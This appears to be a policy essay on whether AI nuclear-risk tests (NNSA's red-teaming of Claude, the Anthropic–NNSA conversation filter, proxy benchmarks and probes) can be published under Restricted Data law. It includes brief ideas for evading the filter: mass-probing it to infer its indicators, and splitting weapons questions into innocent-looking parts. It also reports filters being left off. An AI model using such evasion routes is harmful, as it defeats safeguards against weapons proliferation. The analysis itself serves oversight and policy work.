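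The full account still appears to be unavailable. In correspondence on MuckRock, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests, an NNSA official told a requester that the agency had found the document but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time". She suggested that the summary report, already public, might satisfy him.

DOE has removed most of the substance from the summary, including the main conclusions and the technical appendices. It also withheld the bibliography, even though the physicists had relied on unclassified publications. The compilation rule is a plausible explanation. A library holds thousands of works on physics and explosives, and a list of the ones that helped three people design a bomb would save a reader a lot of time. A list of the public documents that an AI model used to produce a good answer could do the same.

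The National Security Archive accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection but thinks the reviewers went too far. It has appealed the redactions in a second report, which covers the briefings the physicists gave afterwards, because DOE may have withheld facts there that it had already released in the summary.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

The experiment measured what able people could do with a library and a computer. AI developers now want to know whether a model would let such people finish sooner, or let less able people succeed. Only someone who knows the correct answers can judge that, and an AI company's own staff usually don't know them.

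According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use. The pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

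In a classified environment, testers can ask questions that contain Restricted Data, compare the answers with the secret facts, and discuss a worrying answer with colleagues without confirming anything to the public. But because NNSA staff produce the results as part of their jobs, the results are government information, and officials can classify them through the ordinary process. If they do, Anthropic cannot publish the results just because it owns the model.

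Anthropic did not disclose the findings when it announced the pilot, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing. The public learned which models NNSA was testing, roughly when and for what purpose, but not what the testers asked or how Claude did. Livermore's rules in the 1960s allowed slightly more disclosure, since they left the overall verdict unclassified.

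### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The government soon tried to turn this kind of testing into a standing programme. On 24 October 2024, President Biden (2024) set out a policy on AI for the national security agencies in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum, as quoted in a LessWrong post, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop the capability" to test quickly and systematically whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. DOE had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump took office.

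The order called for both classified and unclassified tests, and stated that the classified ones could use Restricted Data. NNSA was to maintain automated evaluations, build an interface for human red-teamers, and find technical and legal ways to move both open-weight and proprietary models into its facilities quickly and securely. The LessWrong post speculated that at least one agency would keep a copy of a company's model for its own use. That possibility is a risk for developers, whose weights are among their most valuable property.

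Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that it replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. DOE still has a part in the policy, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists the Secretary of Energy among its addressees. But a duty that the 2024 memorandum placed on NNSA can be cited as current only if the same duty appears in NSPM-11 or a later order.

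NNSA can test models without such an order, as it did for six months before Biden signed his. Its facilities are also better now. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. But without an order, the agency lacks a deadline and a clear instruction to test every kind of model, including those whose developers have not asked for help.

Another policy from June 2026 does not obviously fill the gap. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the order was meant for models with a large jump in hacking ability, and the classified benchmarks it requires also concern hacking. Even if an agency used this access to ask models nuclear questions,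 the order's nondisclosure requirements would cover all testing.

Voluntary testing also depends on good relations between the company and the government, and Anthropic's relations with the government have been poor. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government put it on a national security blacklist. Intelligence agencies had nevertheless been testing its Mythos model. The article does not mention NNSA, so it is not evidence that the nuclear tests stopped, but it shows how an unrelated dispute could end them.

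### How Anthropic and NNSA built the filter

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA went on to build a nuclear conversation filter, an AI system that reads chats with Claude and labels them as harmful or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

NNSA could not share classified facts about weapons with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with NNSA. Anthropic describes how they worked around this in a post about the project.

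NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA based the list on what its staff had learned from red-teaming, but wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a filter.

To test the filter, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic adjusted the filter in response, and the two organizations repeated the process.

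With this method, a government official can label a prompt harmful without saying whether any statement in it is true or explaining what makes it sensitive. This is much easier to reconcile with the no-comment policy than grading a model's answers would be.

Someone who could run thousands of prompts through the filter and see how it labels each one might work out what NNSA considers sensitive. That is a reason for a developer to keep the filter's individual decisions private, even if it publishes how often they are correct.

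Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but each company would have to choose to adopt it. The filter also works only for models that a company runs on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

### How much the filter's test results show

Anthropic published three figures from what it called preliminary testing. The filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and never labelled a benign prompt as harmful. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

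These figures are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first said the filter had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful. The article was corrected because the filter had instead mislabelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

Anthropic's post gives percentages without the counts behind them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that there were more than 300 prompts, which is enough for an estimate. All of the filter's mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. The 3.8% of labels that were wrong must therefore be the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that got through. If *h* is the share of the test prompts that were harmful, then:

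0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

In a test of 300 prompts, that makes about 220 harmful ones and only about 80 benign ones. The filter missed about 11 of the harmful prompts.

Even with zero false positives on 80 prompts, the filter's true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%, or one benign conversation in 27, by the usual 95% standard. This assumes that the 80 prompts are a fair sample of benign conversations. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction *p* of those conversations, its chance of getting all 80 prompts right is (1 − *p*)^80, which is about 45% when *p* is 1% and 5% when *p* is about 3.7%.

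The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so because the harmful prompts were more numerous. A similar calculation gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%.

When harmful conversations are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most of the filter's flags wrong. Suppose people had 100,000 harmless conversations with a model about nuclear subjects and 10 harmful ones. At a rate of 3.7%, the filter would flag 3,700 harmless conversations and catch nine or ten harmful ones. Even at 0.1%, it would flag 100 harmless conversations, and about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. These conversation counts are invented, but Anthropic does say that nuclear conversations are rare.

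These results apply to real use only if the artificial prompts resembled real conversations, and Anthropic found that they only partly did. It ran the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic, where conversations were more varied than in the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic then used another tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless.

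Anthropic's test design may also have made the filter look better than it is. Both the filter and the test prompts were based on NNSA's guidance, and Anthropic and NNSA improved the filter over several rounds of testing. If the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the filter may already have been adjusted to handle them. Anthropic does not say in its post whether it reserved new prompts for the final figures.

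Anthropic's best evidence that the filter catches harmful conversations in practice comes from its own red-teamers. Some of them sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing about the filter, which flagged them. This is a better test than one whose subjects know the filter is there. But the red-teamers were trying to sound dangerous, whereas a real weapons scientist would probably split a question into innocent-looking parts or present it as reactor engineering.

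The filter's figures also don't measure how much Claude knows, because a model could have an excellent filter whether it knew nothing about weapons or a great deal. The red-teaming tests for that knowledge, but its results remain secret.

### What developers put in their system cards

Developers report most of their safety testing in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models. The cards often have a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The label makes nuclear testing look more prominent than it usually is.

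An online summary of the CBRN section in Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists tests on virology, on acquiring biological weapons and on evading the checks that companies make before they sell DNA. The scenarios behind the company's risk thresholds also focus on biology. Anthropic relied on these tests when it decided to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

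Amazon took a similar approach. The section on CBRN weapons proliferation in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry from a public benchmark. One of the subjects, radiochemical separations, borders on nuclear work. Another benchmark tests whether models can find mistakes in written biology lab procedures. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the report gives 40% to 90% as the usual range for leading models.

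The benchmark uses proxy questions, which cover knowledge that someone making a weapon would need but do not ask for the most dangerous facts themselves. Researchers can therefore publish the questions, and anybody can repeat the test. A nuclear equivalent is possible, since DOE presumes that basic physics is unclassified. It would be harder to write, because the authors would need to know how close their questions could come to classified weapons information, and the guides that set that limit are not public.

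Studies of uplift have the same gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding when a model has given people too much help. It covers nuclear weapons and any other CBRN scenario that aims at 100 or more casualties, but the earlier experiments it describes in detail are about biology. In one, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

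A nuclear version would look much like the Nth Country Experiment with a second team that had an AI model. If the participants did well, their answers could be Restricted Data, a legal problem that Livermore solved with clearances. An ordinary university could not easily hold the answers or find anyone to mark them. Biologists face no equivalent of the born-secret rule, which probably explains part of the imbalance in the cards. The imbalance also exists partly because companies regard biological weapons as the more pressing danger, since a group can obtain the materials more easily.

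Newer system cards are long, and a reader can easily mistake a general statement for evidence about nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released and assessed. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but they are a poor guide to one narrow subject, because a model can be weaker overall and still have learned more about a specialised topic from its training data. To apply the comparison to nuclear weapons, a reader would need to know who had tested the earlier model on them and how.

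OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later it added a passage on the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caution applies to red-teaming of every kind. If NNSA's experts tried for a month to get weapons information out of a model and failed, they would have shown only that their own methods had not worked, and someone else's might.

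The most useful detail in a model card's nuclear section is who marked the answers. Staff without access to Restricted Data can use textbook questions to test whether a model knows the published material, but they cannot tell whether it has worked out something still secret, because they would not recognise it. A high score on such a test shows that the model knows open nuclear science well. A government test may be far more searching, but a company that reports only that one took place tells the reader less.

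Researchers can be much more open when they test a model's judgement about nuclear policy than when they test its technical knowledge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with 76 on escalation in a crisis and 25 each on arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation. Choices varied by model and subject. In the crisis scenarios, how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which state it was advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. Other researchers can reproduce the test because the answers are policy choices and contain no weapon designs.

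| Test | What it measures | Who judges the answers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Whether physicists could design a weapon from open sources | Livermore's weapons experts | An outline of the method, and the verdict |
| NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, 2024 pilot | Whether the model gives out dangerous nuclear information | NNSA's experts | The models and dates, but no findings |
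| The nuclear conversation filter | Whether the filter labels conversations correctly | Anthropic, with NNSA checking the labels | Percentages and a rough number of prompts |
| Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues | Which nuclear policies a model chooses | The researchers | The method and results |

### Whether outsiders should be able to check the results

When tests are secret, the public has to rely on the word of the people who ran them. Outside scientists cannot repeat NNSA's red-teaming, check for badly written questions, debate how to interpret the answers, or tell whether a later model did better or worse. Anthropic and NNSA both have some reason to present their work as a success, since the company sells to the government and has offered the partnership as a "blueprint" for others. Their account may still be true, but readers would normally want independent confirmation of it.

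An accurate safeguard can still fail if it is switched off, and tests of its accuracy would not reveal this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure in biology, and a nuclear filter could fail the same way. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the failure itself. The Next Web notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so.

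Sceptics also doubt that a chatbot's knowledge matters much. A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, which a model cannot supply, and the National Security Archive calls access to these materials the most significant barrier to proliferation. Even the design is hard to pass on in words. When Frank briefed officials on the Nth Country Experiment, he thought most technical people would reject the popular postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, because understanding is much harder to transfer than facts. Historians call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, and people acquire it by doing the work alongside others who already know how.

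The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could weaken this barrier, because a model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals might guide less experienced people through steps that used to require an expert at their side. This could happen even if companies have no interest in weapons. They make their models better at mathematics, programming and science to sell them, and the same skills are useful to a weapons programme.

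They put the argument into a simple model. *P*(*t*) stands for how well a country can hide a weapons programme at time *t*, and *D*(*t*) for how well others can detect it. The difference between them is a "Relative Advantage Index":

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

A positive value means that a secret programme will probably succeed. Allison and Herzog start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, well in the detectors' favour. They let *P* grow along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower later, because companies improve AI continuously. *D* rises in occasional steps because governments have tended to improve inspections only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If AI improves quickly enough, *P* can overtake *D* between steps.

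The authors chose the starting values and growth rates themselves, and they say the model is not meant to predict anything. It shows what would follow if AI helped a great deal, but not whether it does. They acknowledge that there is little systematic research on the subject and that current models' expertise is often narrow and unreliable. They also discuss a sceptic, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have before. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it for other purposes. That is a fair point about learning to use the software, but it is less convincing about learning to cast and machine dangerous metals, which depends on manual skill.

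The Nth Country Experiment gives some support to both sides. Three capable people produced a workable design without AI, so a chatbot may only save time for a government that can recruit good physicists. But Frank doubted that just any physicists could have done it, and a model that supplied the skill others lack would let more people produce such a design. Red-teaming could help settle which view is closer to the truth, but outsiders, frustratingly, cannot see the results.

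The argument for secrecy is that the details would help a weapons programme. DOE would not want to release a transcript of answers that NNSA had confirmed, or a list of the model's mistakes, for the same reason that it has a no-comment policy. Even a table of scores by topic would show a foreign programme which model to consult and when to trust it. The case for keeping these details secret is strong, but an outside scientist could not check the results thoroughly without some of them.

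This defence does not justify everything that developers and officials sometimes withhold. Knowing that a filter's test included 80 benign prompts, or whether the final prompts were new, would not help anyone build a weapon. Neither would knowing how many experts tested a model, how long they spent, or whether they found it more helpful than a good library. Livermore said in the 1960s that its physicists had succeeded, which was alarming news, but kept the design secret. NNSA could release a similar verdict on an AI model, and outside experts with clearances could examine the transcripts and say publicly whether they agreed.

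## Which AI findings could count as Restricted Data

The more a reader could learn about weapons from an AI finding, the more likely it is to count as Restricted Data. Livermore could announce that its physicists had designed a workable bomb because the announcement revealed nothing about the design. Similarly, a model's score of seven correct answers out of ten is a fact about the model, but the answers themselves may contain facts about weapons.

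DOE's definitions support this approach. The *Introduction* to 10 CFR part 1045 defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. A finding can reveal a fact about weapons without stating it, for example by confirming an answer readers already have.

| Finding | What it discloses about the model | What it could disclose about weapons | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
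| Overall score | How much the model knows | Very little, unless the score is nearly perfect on a narrow subject | Low |
| Question set with answers | What the test measures | The answers, and what its authors thought worth asking | Low if it comes from textbooks, high if weapons experts wrote it |
| Transcripts | How the model responds, and when it refuses | Whatever the model said | Depends on the content |
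| Expert grading of each answer | Where the model is reliable | Which technical claims are true | High if the experts have access to Restricted Data |
| Uplift result | How much the model helps people | Little in the comparison, possibly a lot in the participants' work | Low for the comparison, high for the work |
| Probe | Whether the model represents certain knowledge | Which claims are true, if the probe can tell | Depends on how its makers labelled the training examples |
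| A filter's indicator list | What the filter looks for | What officials consider sensitive | Fairly high |
| Open weights | Everything the model can do | Whatever users can get out of it | Unsettled |

### Why some results reveal more than others

An overall score is usually safe because readers can't tell from it which answers to trust. Suppose a model gives ten technical answers and a reader doesn't know which are right. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. If the evaluator reports that six were right, 210 patterns remain, which is the number of ways to choose six answers out of ten. But if she reports that all ten were right, only one pattern remains, and the score reveals as much as marking each answer would.

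A model's test score is sensitive only if readers can put the same questions to the model and whoever marked the answers knew the truth. For example, a perfect score from government experts on published questions about one narrow weapons subject would be sensitive, but a score of 60% on a broad test with unpublished questions would not.

Officials treated the verdict of the Nth Country Experiment as unclassified, though it concerned weapon design at least as closely as an AI model's score on a weapons test does. This is a good answer to the objection a lawyer could raise that the Act covers "all data" concerning weapon design, and that such a score loosely concerns weapon design.

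A question set may be sensitive even without the answers. During Morland's research, the Department of Energy classified a congressman's list of questions about plutonium production. A weapons expert's questions reveal what the expert thinks a bomb-maker would need to know. Textbook questions reveal much less, although a large, well-chosen set could raise the compilation problem. In a 2005 newsletter, the department called compilation and association two of the most difficult concepts in classification, so an outsider is unlikely to be certain which question sets would be classified.

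Transcripts are the most direct case, since they contain the model's statements word for word. If the model refuses every question, its responses disclose almost nothing about weapons, though the questions may disclose something.

The comparison between groups in an uplift study is a number about the model, and it is safe to publish for the same reason an overall score is. The plans or designs that the participants wrote are much more sensitive, because they resemble what Dobson and Selden produced at Livermore, most of which is still secret.

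NNSA let Anthropic's staff see its indicator list for the nuclear conversation filter, but Anthropic did not publish the list. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) suggests why such a list is sensitive. It lets employees with access to classified information collect publications on subjects such as nuclear weapons, but forbids them to limit a collection to publications that contain classified information. Such a collection would show an outsider where to look for classified information, and a precise list of indicators could do the same.

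### Zhang and Henderson on outputs, weights and knowledge

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's outputs can be born secret, and perhaps its weights too. They start from the *Progressive* case because a language model, like Morland, combines facts from many public documents. If a model produced instructions for a nuclear bomb, they write, there would be a "high chance" of liability under the Act even if all the facts were public.

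They go further with open-weight models, suggesting that if a model has absorbed nuclear information during training and the public can retrieve it, the model may be born secret from the moment the information entered the weights. Alternatively, only the weights responsible for that information may be born secret. If the developer can stop the model from giving the information out, they suggest that only the outputs would be born secret. This would favour closed models, whose developers can filter what users see.

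Zhang and Henderson's third point is that the government could cite AI companies' own warnings to show that a developer had "reason to believe" its model's outputs would be harmful, which is the standard in section 2274(b). Companies often warn about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that models were "substantially closer" to posing such risks than a year earlier.

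They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs. They want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises the born-secret question and to evaluate, in particular, open-weight models that may contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research. They point out that large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller developers need a formal process.

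The definition of Restricted Data does not require a human author, so there is a strong argument that it covers model outputs. It is less clear who would have committed an offence, because the Act punishes people and organisations, and a model cannot be a defendant.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a model's text as the speech of the person using it, because the user intends to convey a message with the tool. They were writing about the First Amendment, but their view would make section 2274 awkward to apply. A user who asks a question and reads the answer alone has not communicated it to anyone. The government would have to argue that the developer communicated the answer by sending it to the user, even though nobody at the company had read it. A court might accept that this "transmits" information, but the government would then have to prove the developer's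 state of mind.

An evaluator who publishes a transcript is easier to prosecute on this point than the developer, because she has read the answer and chosen to pass it on.

The distinction between open and closed models makes sense as policy, but it fits the Act poorly. Restricting access to information does not stop it from being Restricted Data, so a filter on a closed model's outputs would not change the status of any Restricted Data in its weights. The filter would affect whether the developer communicates the data and whether it has reason to expect harm. A developer that only keeps the weights commits none of the offences that apply to outsiders unless it acquired the data with the intent that section 2275 requires. Zhang and Henderson's practical conclusion therefore still holds, though it depends on the offences rather than on when the data was born secret. They also concede that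 safeguards added after training are "fairly porous", so open and closed models differ in degree.

Their use of developers' warnings as evidence needs more caution. Section 2274(b) refers to "such data", meaning the particular data that someone communicated. A company's warning that future models might help weapons programmes does not address a specific fact in a specific answer. An internal report showing that the company's current model accurately explains a sensitive step would be much better evidence. But that report would exist only because the company had tested its model, so the law could penalise the developers that look for the problem. Officials could reduce this risk by saying publicly that they would not use good-faith safety testing against a developer, but they do not appear to have done so.

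### Whether weights communicate data

The government has a reasonable argument that publishing a model's weights can fall under section 2274, which covers items "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". A file of weights could incorporate a fact that nobody can read directly from the numbers, and someone who uploads the file transmits it to whoever downloads it.

Roy Oakley's case gives this argument some support. Prosecutors treated the enrichment equipment he took from the Tennessee plant as embodying Restricted Data, though it contained no written explanation. A buyer would have had to examine the equipment to learn from it, just as someone who downloads a model's weights has to run the model and ask it questions.

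The comparison is limited because a piece of equipment has definite dimensions that an engineer can measure, whereas a model's answer can change with the wording of the question and may be wrong. A good physics textbook also helps a clever reader work out things it does not state, and nobody treats it as Restricted Data for that reason. If any source that helped people derive a secret counted as containing it, the Act would cover many of the books in a university library.

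A court could instead ask how much of the information the user has to supply. If ordinary questions reliably produce the same sensitive fact, the weights function much like a document that contains it. If only a weapons designer can obtain the fact, by leading the model step by step and rejecting its mistakes, most of the information comes from the designer. No court has adopted this test, but it would let judges distinguish a model that has stored a secret from one that can reason well about physics.

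Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that only the relevant weights might be secret would be hard to apply. Mark and Scher note that even researchers who study models' internal workings largely do not understand them. A developer trying to remove a model's restricted part would usually not know which weights to delete, and the same weights might also contribute to harmless answers.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. People write and discuss training code, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case did not protect. The comparison is persuasive, but the panel's opinion is a weak precedent because it was withdrawn.

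If Mark and Scher are right, the government could find it easier to restrict weights than a written report about them. It could argue without contradiction that weights express nothing and also communicate Restricted Data. Oakley's equipment was not speech either, and the Act covers objects that incorporate Restricted Data as well as statements about it.

### Unverified and wrong answers

Language models sometimes state false things confidently, so an evaluator may not know whether a technical answer is true. Even a lucky guess about a weapon could be Restricted Data, because the definition does not require anyone to have checked the data. Her uncertainty is more useful as a defence under section 2274(b), because it is harder to show that she had reason to believe a foreign nation would use an answer she thought might be invented.

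A few errors would not make an otherwise accurate answer safe to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* (1999), Morland described the hydrogen bomb "in broad conceptual terms and with some errors", but the government still argued that his article contained classified information. DOE also classified Charles Hansen's letter, which was less accurate than Morland's article.

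A completely false answer is less likely to count as Restricted Data, because an invented number about an imaginary device is hardly a fact or knowledge about weapons. It would also be hard to call the number an undue risk. But the author may never learn that her transcript is harmless because it is false, since an official who told her so would be commenting on its accuracy.

A model's wrong answer can become sensitive once an expert labels it wrong. Judge Warren worried that Morland's article would help a country avoid "blind alleys", and a list of a model's technical mistakes could do the same. An evaluator who withholds only the model's successes could therefore still publish sensitive information.

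Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, questions whether Claude has any nuclear secrets to protect. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter for nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them.

Khlaaf's objection is a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will recite a secret government document. It does not resolve the legal problem, because information can be born secret without coming from the government. Some of the open literature may also still be classified, so a developer cannot be sure that its training data contains no Restricted Data. Her argument is better evidence that the practical danger is small, which matters when officials assess the risk.

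### Whether any authority has applied the Act this way

There appears to be no public record of a court, a prosecutor or DOE treating a chatbot's answer or a model's weights as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson rely on analogies with Morland and Phillips rather than any AI case.

When NNSA's work with Anthropic became public in 2024, Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that AI outputs "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". She was describing a danger to test for and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Anthropic kept offering Claude to the public while NNSA tested it. This suggests that officials did not regard the whole model as born secret, but the evidence is weak because the test results are secret.

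The silence is also hard to interpret because the government seldom prosecutes over Restricted Data. Mark and Scher explain that a trial may force prosecutors to reveal more secrets, so agencies often deal with leaks administratively. Prosecutors can also use other statutes. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed roughly 150 documents to an Israeli contact, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher think he had plainly violated.

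Officials could also have privately asked developers to change a model, so the lack of known cases does not mean the government accepts every release.

### Why confirmation can be more sensitive than the answer

The no-comment policy exists because an expert's confirmation can make a doubtful claim reliable. The Department of Energy defines a comment as any activity that would let someone without access locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate, so even a tick in the margin counts.

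DOE's 2014 bulletin allows employees to read, print and share an unmarked publication that contains classified information, because doing so does not make the information more credible. But if they annotate the publication to show that a passage is accurate, a derivative classifier must review the annotated copy, and the employees must protect it according to the sensitivity of the information. A graded transcript is much like an annotated publication, and may be more sensitive because graders normally check every answer.

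DOE treats foreign secrets similarly. It can move intelligence about another country's nuclear programme out of Restricted Data and into a category with looser controls. But an evaluation of that intelligence that draws on American Restricted Data stays under the stricter controls unless officials specifically decide to move it too.

According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, DOE classified a letter in the *Progressive* case from Argonne scientists to Senator Glenn, which identified published sources that revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Anyone could already have read the sources, but the letter showed which of them scientists at a government laboratory took seriously.

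Skipping the sensitive answers doesn't solve the problem, because a grader who marks 45 out of 50 and declines to comment on the other five shows readers which five she considers sensitive. DOE warns employees about this and advises them to give the same reply to all questions on a classified subject. Following this advice would mean leaving the whole subject out of the test, including the answers that were safe to grade.

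Cleared experts can still help with some public studies. DOE lets employees discuss specific information they know is unclassified when their official duties require it, so a laboratory could assign them to check a test built entirely from declassified facts. According to the bulletin, DOE may also need to discuss classified information in the open literature because of safety, public health "or other concerns". DOE could conceivably use this exception to support a warning about a dangerous model, but the department would make that decision, not the expert or the researcher.

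### Three invented findings

The same questions can be put to any finding, and the following examples show how much the answers vary. All three are invented.

In the first case, a university team with no government funding writes 200 multiple-choice questions from textbooks on physics and reactor engineering. A model scores 87%, and the team wants to publish the score and the questions. In the second, an AI company has three weapons scientists with access to Restricted Data grade a model's 50 long answers about weapon design. They mark each step right, wrong or incomplete, and the company wants to publish the graded transcripts. In the third, an academic group trains a probe on its own model to detect knowledge about nuclear weapons and plans to release the probe and the model's weights together.

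| Question | Textbook score | Graded transcripts | Probe and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject covered? | Partly, since it includes energy production | Yes, as weapon design | Yes, if they contain or reveal technical facts |
| Have officials declassified it? | Probably most of it | Perhaps some steps, but readers cannot tell which | Unknown for much of what the model learned |
| Who produced it? | A private team | A company, using experts who learned from the government | A private group |
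| Did a cleared source confirm it? | No | Yes, step by step | No, if the labels came from open sources |
| How likely is injury? | Very unlikely | Likely, if the steps are accurate and new to readers | Unlikely from a simple probe, uncertain from the weights |

The textbook study is very low risk. Nearly everything in it is presumed unclassified under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data; FRD and TFNI are related categories). Information about civilian reactors is presumed unclassified, except for enrichment technology, so the team should limit any enrichment questions to the general descriptions that DOE presumes unclassified.

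The multiple-choice format also helps because the model can only pick an option that the team wrote, so it cannot add a new technical explanation. If the team asked for essays instead and published the best ones, it would have to review the model's writing, and the textbooks would no longer be enough to judge what was safe. Adding a retired weapons designer to the marking team would also cause problems, even if the questions stayed the same.

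The graded transcripts are the clearest case for treating a finding as classified from the start. The model wrote the answers, and the company may believe that it learned everything from the internet, but the transcripts still contain the experts' confirmation. The experts could face sanctions if they graded the answers outside official channels, and the company could be accused of conspiracy under section 2277.

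If NNSA arranged the grading, officials could classify the results, as they can with NNSA's tests of Claude. The company should therefore agree with NNSA beforehand on what it may publish, such as the number of answers tested and an overall verdict. Removing the model's answers but publishing their grades would not protect the information if readers could recreate the answers by asking the same questions.

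The probe is the hardest case of the three because probes that look alike can reveal very different things. A probe that detects only whether a conversation concerns nuclear weapons reveals nothing about how the weapons work. One that separates true technical statements from false ones is closer to an automatic grader. If cleared experts labelled its training examples, releasing it would pass on some of their knowledge to everyone who downloaded it.

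Suppose the group used only textbook facts as labels. Users might then try the probe on claims that no textbook covers. If 30% of those claims are true, and the probe accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the chance that an accepted claim is true is:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 63%

Confirmation from an expert who accepted 99% of true claims and only 1% of false ones would raise the probability to about 98%. These figures are made up, and a probe could easily perform worse on subjects outside its training examples. But the calculation shows that an imperfect probe can reveal some information, though much less than an expert's confirmation would.

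The weights need a separate judgement, partly because users could combine them with the probe, for example by generating many claims and keeping those the probe accepts. Researchers can sometimes also use a probe's results to strengthen a behaviour in the model. If the group has no evidence that the model contains information beyond what is in open textbooks, the case for treating the weights as Restricted Data is weak. If its own tests suggest that the model does, the group should seek advice before releasing anything beyond the method, which it could demonstrate on a harmless subject such as chess openings.

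### Designing a study that stays publishable

A researcher has the most control before she collects any data, because she can still choose a design that never produces the sensitive material. Once she has detailed transcripts, she has to store them, decide who may see them and resist the temptation to have an expert check them. Each safer design gives up some scientific value.

The simplest test uses questions from open sources, so other researchers can repeat it and correct its mistakes. But it measures knowledge of published science, which is only loosely related to what a weapons programme needs. A model that fails undergraduate reactor physics is unlikely to be much use to such a programme, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, because the best models may all do well on textbook questions, partly from having been trained on them.

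NNSA could make open tests more informative by giving several models both an open test and a classified one, then publishing only whether the two tests ranked the models in roughly the same order. If they did, outsiders could rely on the open test with more confidence. DOE would have to agree that the result was safe to release, and NNSA would have to repeat the comparison as models changed.

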